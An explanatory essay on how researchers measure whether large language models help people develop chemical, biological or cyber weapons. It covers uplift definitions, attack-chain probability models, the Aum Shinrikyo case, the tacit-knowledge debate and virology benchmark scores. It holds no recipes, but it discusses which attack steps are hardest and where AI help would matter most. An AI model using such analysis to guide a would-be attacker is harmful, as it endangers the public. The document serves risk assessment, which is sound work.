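# Can a few experiments show whether AI makes weapons development easier?

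## What it would mean for AI to be a force multiplier

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, universities and government laboratories have run experiments to find out whether AI makes it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or tools for cyberattacks. Most of the experiments concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a common design, one group of people gets an LLM, another has only the ordinary internet, and researchers compare what the two groups manage to do.

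Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices with and without LLMs and got different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on difficult biology questions as novices without them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory and found no significant difference in how many completed the core tasks. Better AI in one study is unlikely to explain the gap, since both used models from around the middle of 2025. But the studies measured different skills, and neither tested whether novices could develop a weapon.

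### What gets multiplied

"Force multiplier" is a military term. Citizendium's *Force multiplier* quotes the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who define it as anything that significantly increases a force's combat potential and so makes its mission more likely to succeed. In a stricter, arithmetical sense, the multiplier is five if a hundred soldiers with satellite navigation can do the work of five hundred without it. The website The Navalist carries a complaint that loose usage has made the term meaningless. If it covers anything that raises the chance of success, then sending more soldiers is a force multiplier too.

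The same looseness affects talk about AI and terrorism. Someone who calls AI a force multiplier for attackers could have in mind the number of people able to make an attempt, the chance that an attempt succeeds, the speed of the work, or the harm that a successful attack does. Some rough bookkeeping helps here:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average harm of a success. Speed has no letter of its own. Faster work allows more attempts in a year and gives the police less time to notice, so it acts through *N* and *p*.

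AI can increase the number of attempts while lowering their average chance of success. In a hypothetical world with two attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year. If a chatbot leads to eighteen more attempts a year, all by beginners with a 1% chance, attempts increase tenfold but expected successes slightly less than double, to 0.38. The claim that "AI multiplies the threat by ten" would be true in this world if "threat" meant the number of attempts, but not if it meant expected successes.

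Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about more than one of these quantities. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he fears that AI will give malicious but otherwise average people abilities they now lack, and that it will let people who already have expertise do damage on a larger scale. An experiment on novices provides evidence about the first fear but very little about the second.

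### Uplift, baseline and threat model

Researchers usually speak of *uplift*, the change in what a person or group can achieve with AI compared with what they could achieve with other available tools. *Relative uplift* is the ratio of the success rates with and without AI, and *absolute uplift* is the difference between them in percentage points. The *baseline* is what the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI. A *threat model* is an explicit description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they have and which route they take.

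Suppose a researcher asks people to carry out a demanding but harmless laboratory procedure and gives half of them a new chatbot. All the figures in the table are invented, and the chatbot is the same throughout.

| Who, against which baseline, on which outcome | Comparison group | With the new chatbot | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet, whole procedure finished | 4% | 8% | 2 | 4 points |
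| Novices, one printed textbook, whole procedure finished | 1% | 8% | 8 | 7 points |
| Novices, internet and last year's chatbot, whole procedure finished | 7% | 8% | 1.14 | 1 point |
| Trained biologists, internet, whole procedure finished | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 15 points |
| Novices, internet, opening step finished | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points |
| Novices, internet, product good enough to use | 1% | 1% | 1 | 0 points |

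An honest press release could report an eightfold gain or no gain. The chatbot increases novices' success rate by a larger ratio, but it adds fifteen successes per hundred attempts among biologists and four among novices. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each group would ever try. That estimate has to come from the threat model, because a trial of volunteers can't measure it.

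*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the main measure be the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. This ratio has no units, so it can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. But it is unreliable when unaided performance is near zero. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small study, one lucky participant with AI would be enough to produce that result.

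The real studies differ on all of these choices. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group avoid the AI summaries that now appear in Google results. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the participants' devices and on the network, and also blocked e-mail, messaging and posting to forums. Both baselines are reasonable, but each uses a somewhat artificial version of the internet, and a real attacker could also ask another person for help.

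The definition of "novice" also differs between studies. Zhang and colleagues used it to mean someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Hong and colleagues recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, though half came from biological fields. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required at least one college-level course for their biology scenarios and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the subject.

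*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) calls the notion of uplift "not well defined" and argues that an explicit threat model should determine which outcome to measure. For a lone, unskilled person who wants to cause a public disturbance, the right outcome might be a yes-or-no measure of whether they can complete a procedure with poor equipment. For someone who needs a certain quantity of a substance, the yield of a harmless stand-in would be a better measure.

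Published definitions of uplift conflict. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic uses the term mainly for CBRN risks but, according to the paper, gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means the improvement of one model version over another, with no human users involved.

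Gupta and colleagues reserve CBRN uplift for people who are not specialists, so a chatbot that doubled an experienced chemist's output would provide none. RAND's wording, by contrast, would count a chatbot that helps a pupil with algebra as providing uplift. Kelly and colleagues also observe that the word "uplift" presupposes improvement, but AI can hinder people too. Some participants in the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues found the model's answers so long that sifting through them slowed the work. Defining uplift as a change allows it to be negative.

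### Four claims that tend to run together

*The model can provide dangerous information.* Researchers can test this without human users by asking the model questions and grading the answers. A correct answer doesn't show whether the same information is available in a library, or whether a beginner would think to ask for it or recognise it. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise exercises that stop as soon as harmful content appears, because these don't test whether a person could use it.

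Showing that a model helps people on a task requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for written and computer-based tasks. Their data also show that a model's knowledge doesn't fully translate into help for the user, because LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices using LLMs.

*The model helps people complete a weapon.* A weapon requires materials, production, a means of delivery and considerable concealment. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reports that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help make real pathogenic viruses or bacteria. A demonstration might never be lawful, because developing a weapon's components for it would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. For biology, then, this claim rests on inference from experiments with harmless substitutes. It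 is also the claim closest to the thresholds at which developers promise to act. Gupta and colleagues read company safety frameworks as largely concerned with whether a model enables reliable production and deployment.

*The model raises the risk of attacks.* This depends on motive as well as skill. Transformer points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that people with the skill do not necessarily want to use it. That is a good reason not to assume that more people will carry out attacks just because more people could, but it is less reassuring than it looks. People who spend years on a doctorate may be unusually unlikely to want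 mass murder, and Amodei's concern is with people who already have the motive and lack only the skill. A quarter of a century without a worse attack is also little evidence about the likelihood of very rare events.

Someone can therefore, without contradiction, accept that models contain dangerous knowledge and help with biology questions, doubt that they help anyone finish a weapon, and be undecided about the risk of attacks. Many public disagreements about AI and weapons seem to be between people defending different claims from this list.

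### Which attackers, and which AI

Threat models usually start from one of four kinds of actor. A *lone novice* has no relevant training and few resources. A *trained individual* has the science, and perhaps access to a laboratory, but works alone. A *group* can divide the labour and raise money. A *state* has institutions, staff and time. Groups and states can have gaps in their knowledge too, which is some reason to doubt that AI helps most where knowledge is scarcest. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists. According to one hypothesis, which *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) repeats, its biological programme failed partly because its lead scientist, a virologist with a doctorate, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it makes. The same paper suggests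 that an LLM might have helped Iraq's state programme with a technical problem. Both examples rely on hindsight, and nobody knows whether a better-informed Aum would have succeeded.

It is just as unclear which living people would gain most from AI. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Hindustan Times that people with an advanced biology degree might be more likely to benefit than those with no scientific background. Joe Torres, an author of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, said that the field lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced laboratory workers more than people who are adept at using AI. Researchers also cannot recruit actual terrorists for their studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, acknowledges that a study of misuse by terrorists has to assume which of their traits matter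 and find volunteers who share them.

The type of AI differs as well. A *chatbot* answers questions in ordinary language. An *agent* is an LLM that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A *biological design tool* is a specialised model that predicts things such as the structure of a protein or the effect of a mutation. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of one such tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and understood little of the result. Chatbots spread existing competence to more people, whereas design tools might let skilled people make something new, which in the notation above is closer to *h* than to *N*. These types are starting to overlap, and Richard Moulange, also of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects that agents will soon run the design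 tools and explain the output in plain words. The February studies mainly tested chatbots, so they cannot show how much difference that would make.

### From a classroom exercise to controlled trials

Researchers have studied these questions in half a dozen ways. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, used to score AI systems. In a *red-team exercise*, people play the attacker or probe a model for dangerous help. In a *planning trial*, people write attack plans or answers with or without AI, and experts grade them. A *laboratory trial* compares how people do physical laboratory work with and without AI. A *cyber range* is a closed computer network used as a practice target, so that an attack can run without harming anyone. *Expert elicitation* collects probability judgements from specialists by a set procedure. Some of the trials are *randomized controlled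 trials*, in which chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything else.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first widely cited human study, an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in the sciences, had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert to cause a pandemic. They collected the names of four candidate pathogens, pointers to published laboratory protocols, and advice on obtaining materials and outside help. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified such agents.

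The exercise supports much less than that. It had no control group, so nobody can tell what the same students would have found in an hour with only a search engine. The students could also use search engines on their own devices while the chatbots ran, and they had heard experts discuss biological risk beforehand. No one attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues call the method "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments" and concede that chatbots could not yet reliably walk a non-expert through the whole process. They had decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 could produce relevant information, but they drew a conclusion about access to weapons from it.

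Later studies added a comparison group, then laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND study that randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with or without an LLM, using models from the summer of 2023. In December 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, reported a laboratory pilot with ten employees. The trial by Hong and colleagues, two months later, had 153 participants. By March 2026 enough people had experience of such work for Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) to interview 16 of them about what goes wrong, in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*. In July Gupta and colleagues extended planning trials to all four CBRN domains, and measured separately how much a model helps people write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them revise one.

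## How an effect at one step changes the chance of a finished weapon

Most uplift experiments test one kind of work, such as answering questions, drafting a plan or carrying out a laboratory procedure, but a weapon requires many kinds. The *attack chain* is the sequence of steps from intending an attack to using the weapon, each of which can fail. For a biological weapon, the attacker has to choose an agent, obtain materials, produce the agent, check that it works, keep it usable and release it, all without getting caught. Chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks have different steps, but the chance of success is calculated the same way.

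In the simplest model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts, *N*, times this product.

If building a weapon takes seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance of success is 0.8%. Olvera uses this example in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* to argue that the odds will stay extremely low even if an LLM helps with some of the steps. If AI raises the chance at three of the steps from 50% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 0.8³ × 0.5⁴, or 3.2%. That is still low, as Olvera predicts, but about four times as high as before.

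The factor of four comes entirely from the three aided steps. The chance of success at each rises by a factor of 1.6, and 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 4.1. The relative uplift for the whole chain is the product of the relative uplifts at each step, however hard the unaided steps are. The absolute uplift is the starting chance × (relative uplift − 1), so it shrinks when any step gets harder. The table shows variations on this example.

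| Chain of seven steps | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50%; AI raises three to 80% | 0.78% | 3.2% | 4.1 | 2.4 points |
| The same, but one unaided step is at 1% | 0.016% | 0.064% | 4.1 | 0.05 points |
| The same, but one unaided step is impossible | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 points |
| Six at 50%, one at 1%; AI raises only the hard step, to 10% | 0.016% | 0.16% | 10 | 0.14 points |

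Replacing one unaided step with a step that succeeds 1% of the time doesn't change the ratio, but it makes the absolute gain about fifty times smaller. In a thousand attempts, expected successes would rise from 0.16 to 0.64, instead of from 8 to 32. A remaining hard step therefore keeps the number of extra successes small, which supports the argument that AI can't matter much, but it doesn't reduce the ratio unless the step is impossible. An extra 0.05 percentage points is negligible for a burglary, but perhaps not for an epidemic, because a single success could do much more harm.

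The last row of the table is a reason to study the hardest steps. A step that already works 90% of the time can become at most 1.11 times as likely to succeed, whereas one that works 1% of the time can become up to 100 times as likely.

None of these percentages was measured, and even the number of steps depends partly on who draws up the list. Someone who splits a 50% step into two and gives each half 50% has halved the estimated chance of a finished weapon without any new evidence. Each half should get about 71%, which keeps their combined chance at 50%.

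### Dependent steps, second tries and divided labour

Multiplication is always valid if each figure is the chance of success at that step *given* success at all the earlier ones. It goes wrong when the figures are averages measured separately. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are capable and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at every step is 50%, which again suggests a 0.8% chance of completing seven steps. The true average is 24%, about thirty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the capable half. The gap arises because anyone who has passed the first step is probably one of the capable people, so their chance at the second is 82% rather than 50%.

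Researchers therefore can't tell how many participants could pass several tasks in sequence just from knowing that half passed each one. They have to follow the same people from one task to the next. Help from AI may also carry over between tasks, as may bad advice. For example, a person who learns to recognise a failed culture at one stage can use the lesson at another.

People can also retry a failed step. A step with a 10% chance per try has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries. If AI doubles the chance per try to 20%, the chance over ten tries rises to 89%, only about 1.4 times as high, because retrying already made success likely without AI. But AI that makes each try faster allows more tries before the money runs out or the police intervene. Trials with short and long deadlines could therefore measure different uplift from the same model.

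But retrying helps only people who notice they have failed. Olvera points out that testing biological material is slow and risky, and that people who skip the tests may discover a failure three steps later. People working in a secret laboratory also can't easily call a technician when a machine breaks.

Groups can give each step to the person who does it best. Someone with an 80% chance of completing the step they specialise in and a 20% chance at each of six others has a 0.005% chance of completing all seven. Seven such people, each with a different speciality, would have a 21% chance, though this ignores the difficulty of finding one another, working together and keeping the secret. If AI could replace some of the missing specialists, it would help someone working alone far more than a group that already has them.

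AI may also change how many people try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes this in a model of "lone wolf" attacks, in which one to five people try to start an epidemic. The model has six parameters: how many people of each type exist, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. Righetti compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI coaches people well in both laboratory work and planning.

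In Righetti's model, this AI raises the share of laboratory-trained biologists with doctorates who could make a virus from about 20% to 40%, and the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who could do so from about 1% to 11%. The biologists' share rises by more percentage points, but the graduates' share grows by a larger factor. The number of people able to carry out the work grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because the newly capable people mostly come from groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try, even after assuming that AI doubles the rate at which they do. All of these inputs are judgements, and the 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. The model's structure is more useful than its totals, because readers who disagree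 can see which number they would change.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed preferred the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which several imperfect layers of defence lie behind one another. They rejected the idea that a single hard step blocks every attempt now and that removing it would make success certain. In the Swiss cheese picture, removing two layers can increase the risk by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. For example, if two independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, 1% get through. Removing either barrier raises that to 10%, and removing both raises it to 100%.

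### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain model to ask who is most likely to carry out a biological attack. In the model, an actor with more "power" is more likely to succeed at every step. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones.

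A cruder version with invented numbers has 10,000 weak actors with a 20% chance of success at each step and ten strong actors with a 90% chance. Each actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes among 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

With seven steps, a success almost certainly comes from one of the ten, but with three it probably comes from the crowd. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern with a more careful model in *Who Should We Fear More*. According to its abstract, the expected perpetrator of an attack would be powerful, but weaker actors can quickly become the likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

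AI could produce this reversal without removing any steps. If it raised the weak actors' chance from 20% to 40% at all seven steps, their expected successes would rise 128-fold, from 0.13 to 16. If it did so at only one step, their expected successes would double to 0.26. The effect therefore depends heavily on how many steps AI helps with, and existing tests cover the steps unevenly. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of bioweapon development less well than the laboratory side.

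In Sandberg and Nelson's model, when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on actors. Montague (2023) bases an argument on this point in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*. Montague claims that, for a newly designed organism meant to spread widely, finding out whether it really spreads is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the preceding steps. Spread depends mostly on the environment and the hosts, so no computer can calculate it from the organism's design. If this is right, only well-resourced and deliberate programmes can produce such an agent, and the many weak actors hardly matter.

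The claim about calculation is persuasive, but the multiplier is Montague's own estimate, not a measurement. The argument also covers only novel agents with very large consequences, so it leaves open how much AI helps someone with a less ambitious aim. Montague also says Sandberg and Nelson found that most of the danger comes from the many weak actors, but according to their abstract, powerful actors are the greater danger unless the chain is short.

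People also disagree about which actors deserve the most attention. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism is rare mainly because of technological limits, and that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced actors who would act if the technology became accessible. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the 2020 model, think the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes their warning that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

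### Where past programmes failed

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks harmed no one. The best evidence about why they failed comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project over several years.

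The cult does not seem to have been short of money. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, in the same range as estimates for the biological programmes of South Africa ($30 million) and Iraq ($80 million).

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, calls the cult's biological failure "over determined". Aum probably never had a strain that could cause disease. If it had obtained one, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude methods of release would have reached few other people. As an illustration, if each of these four steps had a 5% chance of success, perfect help with one would have raised the overall chance twentyfold, but only to one in 8,000. Correcting a single misunderstanding,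 such as the lead scientist's supposed confusion about bacteria and toxins, might therefore have changed very little.

The cult was also bad at noticing failure. Mice given one of its products stayed healthy, as did members accidentally exposed to the material, but Aum went ahead with the attacks. It retried for years and learned little. Better advice might have helped it find the fault, but it might equally have persuaded the leaders to abandon biology sooner and put everything into chemical weapons, which they eventually turned to. A chain model of one weapon leaves out this kind of substitution.

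Concealment made other steps harder for Aum. According to Bleek, the cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. An attacker's chance of escaping detection also depends on how the police respond. After neighbours complained about a foul smell in 1993, police collected samples from the area but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

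Aum's chemical programme got much further. At the launch of his team's report, published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Danzig contrasted the "hands-on feel" that growing bacteria requires with chemistry, where a suitably trained person can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). But the cult released the sarin poorly. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that its members had not worked out where and how to release it. The weak steps differ between weapons, so we can't assume that an estimate of AI's effect on a biological chain also holds for a chemical one.

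Aum Shinrikyo failed despite its resources and dedicated staff, which Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is far harder than many people had claimed. Bleek partly agrees, but thinks that the cult's bungling contributed about as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty did, and that later groups may be less inept. We can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Because the cult probably failed at the beginning of the process, the case is also only indirect evidence about whether it could have handled a working agent.

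Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that success also depends on how a programme organises its work, manages its people and shares knowledge. Poor organisation held back large state programmes, and the same problems appeared in the South African and Aum programmes. Secrecy makes these problems worse because it stops people from sharing what they know. A list of technical steps easily misses these problems, and so does a trial in which each participant works alone in a well-run laboratory.

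### How much protection does inexperience provide?

Much of the argument about AI and biology concerns *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or watching. If the hard steps mostly require such skill, a chatbot that explains everything correctly may still help a beginner very little.

Olvera argues that almost every laboratory step depends on "good hands". Even pipetting, the transfer of small volumes of liquid, takes judgement and practice. Living material spoils, sometimes for reasons that nobody has published, and instruments have quirks that newcomers normally learn about from colleagues. Ouagrham-Gormley goes further in a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), arguing that AI and other new tools don't remove this barrier because using them requires new expertise. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues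 gives the sceptics some support, since fewer than 8% of novices completed the core workflow.

The dispute predates chatbots. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* listed among the field's "myths" the idea that do-it-yourself biology could offer bioterrorists the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio called the barrier itself a myth. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors argued that inexperience is weak protection. They object that "tacit knowledge" covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, and that treating all of this as one obstacle makes it look bigger than it is.

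Jia and colleagues rank the skills by how long they estimate a beginner would need to learn them. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Running a whole procedure in order and recognising common faults takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They accept that the skills that take longest to learn are real barriers for novices, but claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only the skills that are quickest to learn.

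Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can acquire those basic skills. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biological systems, and amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home. These numbers are strong evidence that many people can learn basic technique. But most students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice mistakes, and they can ask for help without arousing suspicion. A person working in secret may have none of these advantages. Aum's chief biologist had done doctoral work in virology, far more training than Jia and colleagues consider necessary for basic skills, but Bleek concludes that he lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria.

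The disagreement is mainly about whether routine lab work alone can ever produce a dangerous result, and less about how long it takes to learn to pipette. If it can, a patient person can overcome inexperience by practising, and a trial that stops after a few weeks will underestimate how many people could succeed. If every realistic route eventually requires someone to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, at least one step requires skill that practice won't build quickly. It is hard to settle this with public evidence, because a convincing demonstration would have to specify the route.

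Jia and colleagues leave AI's effect on the barrier to a later article, but they borrow a useful distinction from earlier research. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is held in the body, like muscle memory. "Communal" knowledge is spread across a team. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. A chatbot can't practise for a user, but it may be able to supply judgement that experts have written down in scattered places, or help a beginner interpret a failed experiment. So AI might help least with the manual skills that Jia and colleagues consider quick to learn, and more with some of the judgement that both sides consider slow to learn. Testing this has to include troubleshooting as well as factual recall.

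## Benchmark tests of knowledge and troubleshooting

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) uses written questions to measure how well a model can work out why an experiment failed. Its 322 questions concern practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio chose methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out general laboratory technique and overtly hazardous material.

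### Making and scoring a benchmark

Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the VCT's questions and reviewed one another's work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

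SecureBio gave questions to 36 virology experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues. On average they got 22.1% right. The scoring is strict, so this average, which Hindustan Times calls "measly", understates how well they judged individual statements. An expert who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get all of seven statements right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷), if the errors are independent. At 91% per statement, the score would be 52%. A model can therefore more than double the experts' score while being only moderately better at judging statements. The advantage of such strict scoring is that ticking seven statements at random succeeds less than 1% of the time.

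LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers biology research more broadly, with multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, figures, databases, DNA sequences and laboratory procedures. For the ProtocolQA section, the question writers put a serious error into a published procedure, described the result and asked how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of these questions so that the model has to write a short answer, which is harder and closer to what a user would need.

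But marking thousands of written answers by hand is slow. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried using software to grade step-by-step laboratory instructions, and concluded that the software's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

OpenAI compares its models with strong experts. For most tests it uses the 80th percentile, the score that only a fifth of the experts beat. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI built the third test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and made the fourth from procedures that scientists had used themselves and had either altered or never published.

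| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The 80% in the third row is the score for giving the most common expert answer to every question. That answer therefore differed from the official one on about 12 of the 60 questions. The score alone doesn't show whether the experts or the answer key was wrong on those questions.

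### What low scores used to rule out

As long as models scored well below experts, benchmark results were reassuring. Answering a well-posed question is easier than guiding a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, so a model that fails at the questions will probably fail at the guidance too. But a high score doesn't show that a model can guide a beginner.

Comparing models with experts was a questionable way to judge how much they could help novices. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored about 5% on the VCT. A model scoring 15% would have done worse than virologists, who scored 22%, but it would have given about three times as many right answers as the novices. The comparison with experts made more sense for judging whether a model could replace a specialist whom an attacker lacks.

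Models then overtook the experts. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 a leading reasoning model outscored 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. They also list a RAND comparison of biology benchmarks by Dev, Teague and colleagues among the works in which models matched or sometimes beat human experts. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, more than any of the experts who had taken it. Many of those experts had answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are imprecise, but the model's thirty-point lead over their average is too large for that to explain.

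Hindustan Times reports that such results influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. "Could no longer rule out" accurately describes what the benchmarks had shown, because they had undermined the earlier argument for reassurance and no other argument had yet replaced it.

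On ProtocolQA, Astra falls short of the expert threshold even if every refusal counts as a right answer. OpenAI nevertheless treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, its label for models that can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It calls this a precaution and says further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

A benchmark can also become *saturated*, meaning that it no longer separates better models from worse ones, usually because most of them answer nearly everything correctly. OpenAI suspects that two of the four tests in the table are saturated and is considering retiring them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined the problem with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from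 weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though some still distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks.

An average score can hide gains of this kind. Suppose a model answers everything except the hardest tenth of a benchmark, scoring 90%, and its successor scores 92%. The improvement looks small, but the successor solves a fifth of the questions that no earlier model could solve. If those questions correspond to the hard steps of an attack chain, this two-point gain could matter more than the previous twenty-point gain.

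Low scores are still some evidence that a model wouldn't give more capable attackers much help. OpenAI has a second threshold, "Critical", for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human intervention. It tests for this with prediction tasks based on unpublished experiments, such as predicting how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Astra's best score on that task was 0.40, below the 0.60 that OpenAI had set as the bar, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The model fell short on all four such tasks, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to be treated as Critical.

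The threshold for this benchmark has much less support than the one for the VCT. OpenAI chose it after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that setting it was difficult. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.59 would give a weapons scientist little help, or that one scoring 0.61 would give a lot of help.

### What can distort a score

A misleadingly high score can suggest danger where there is little, but a misleadingly low one is worse for safety decisions because people can use it to revive the argument that a model is too weak to help with weapons development.

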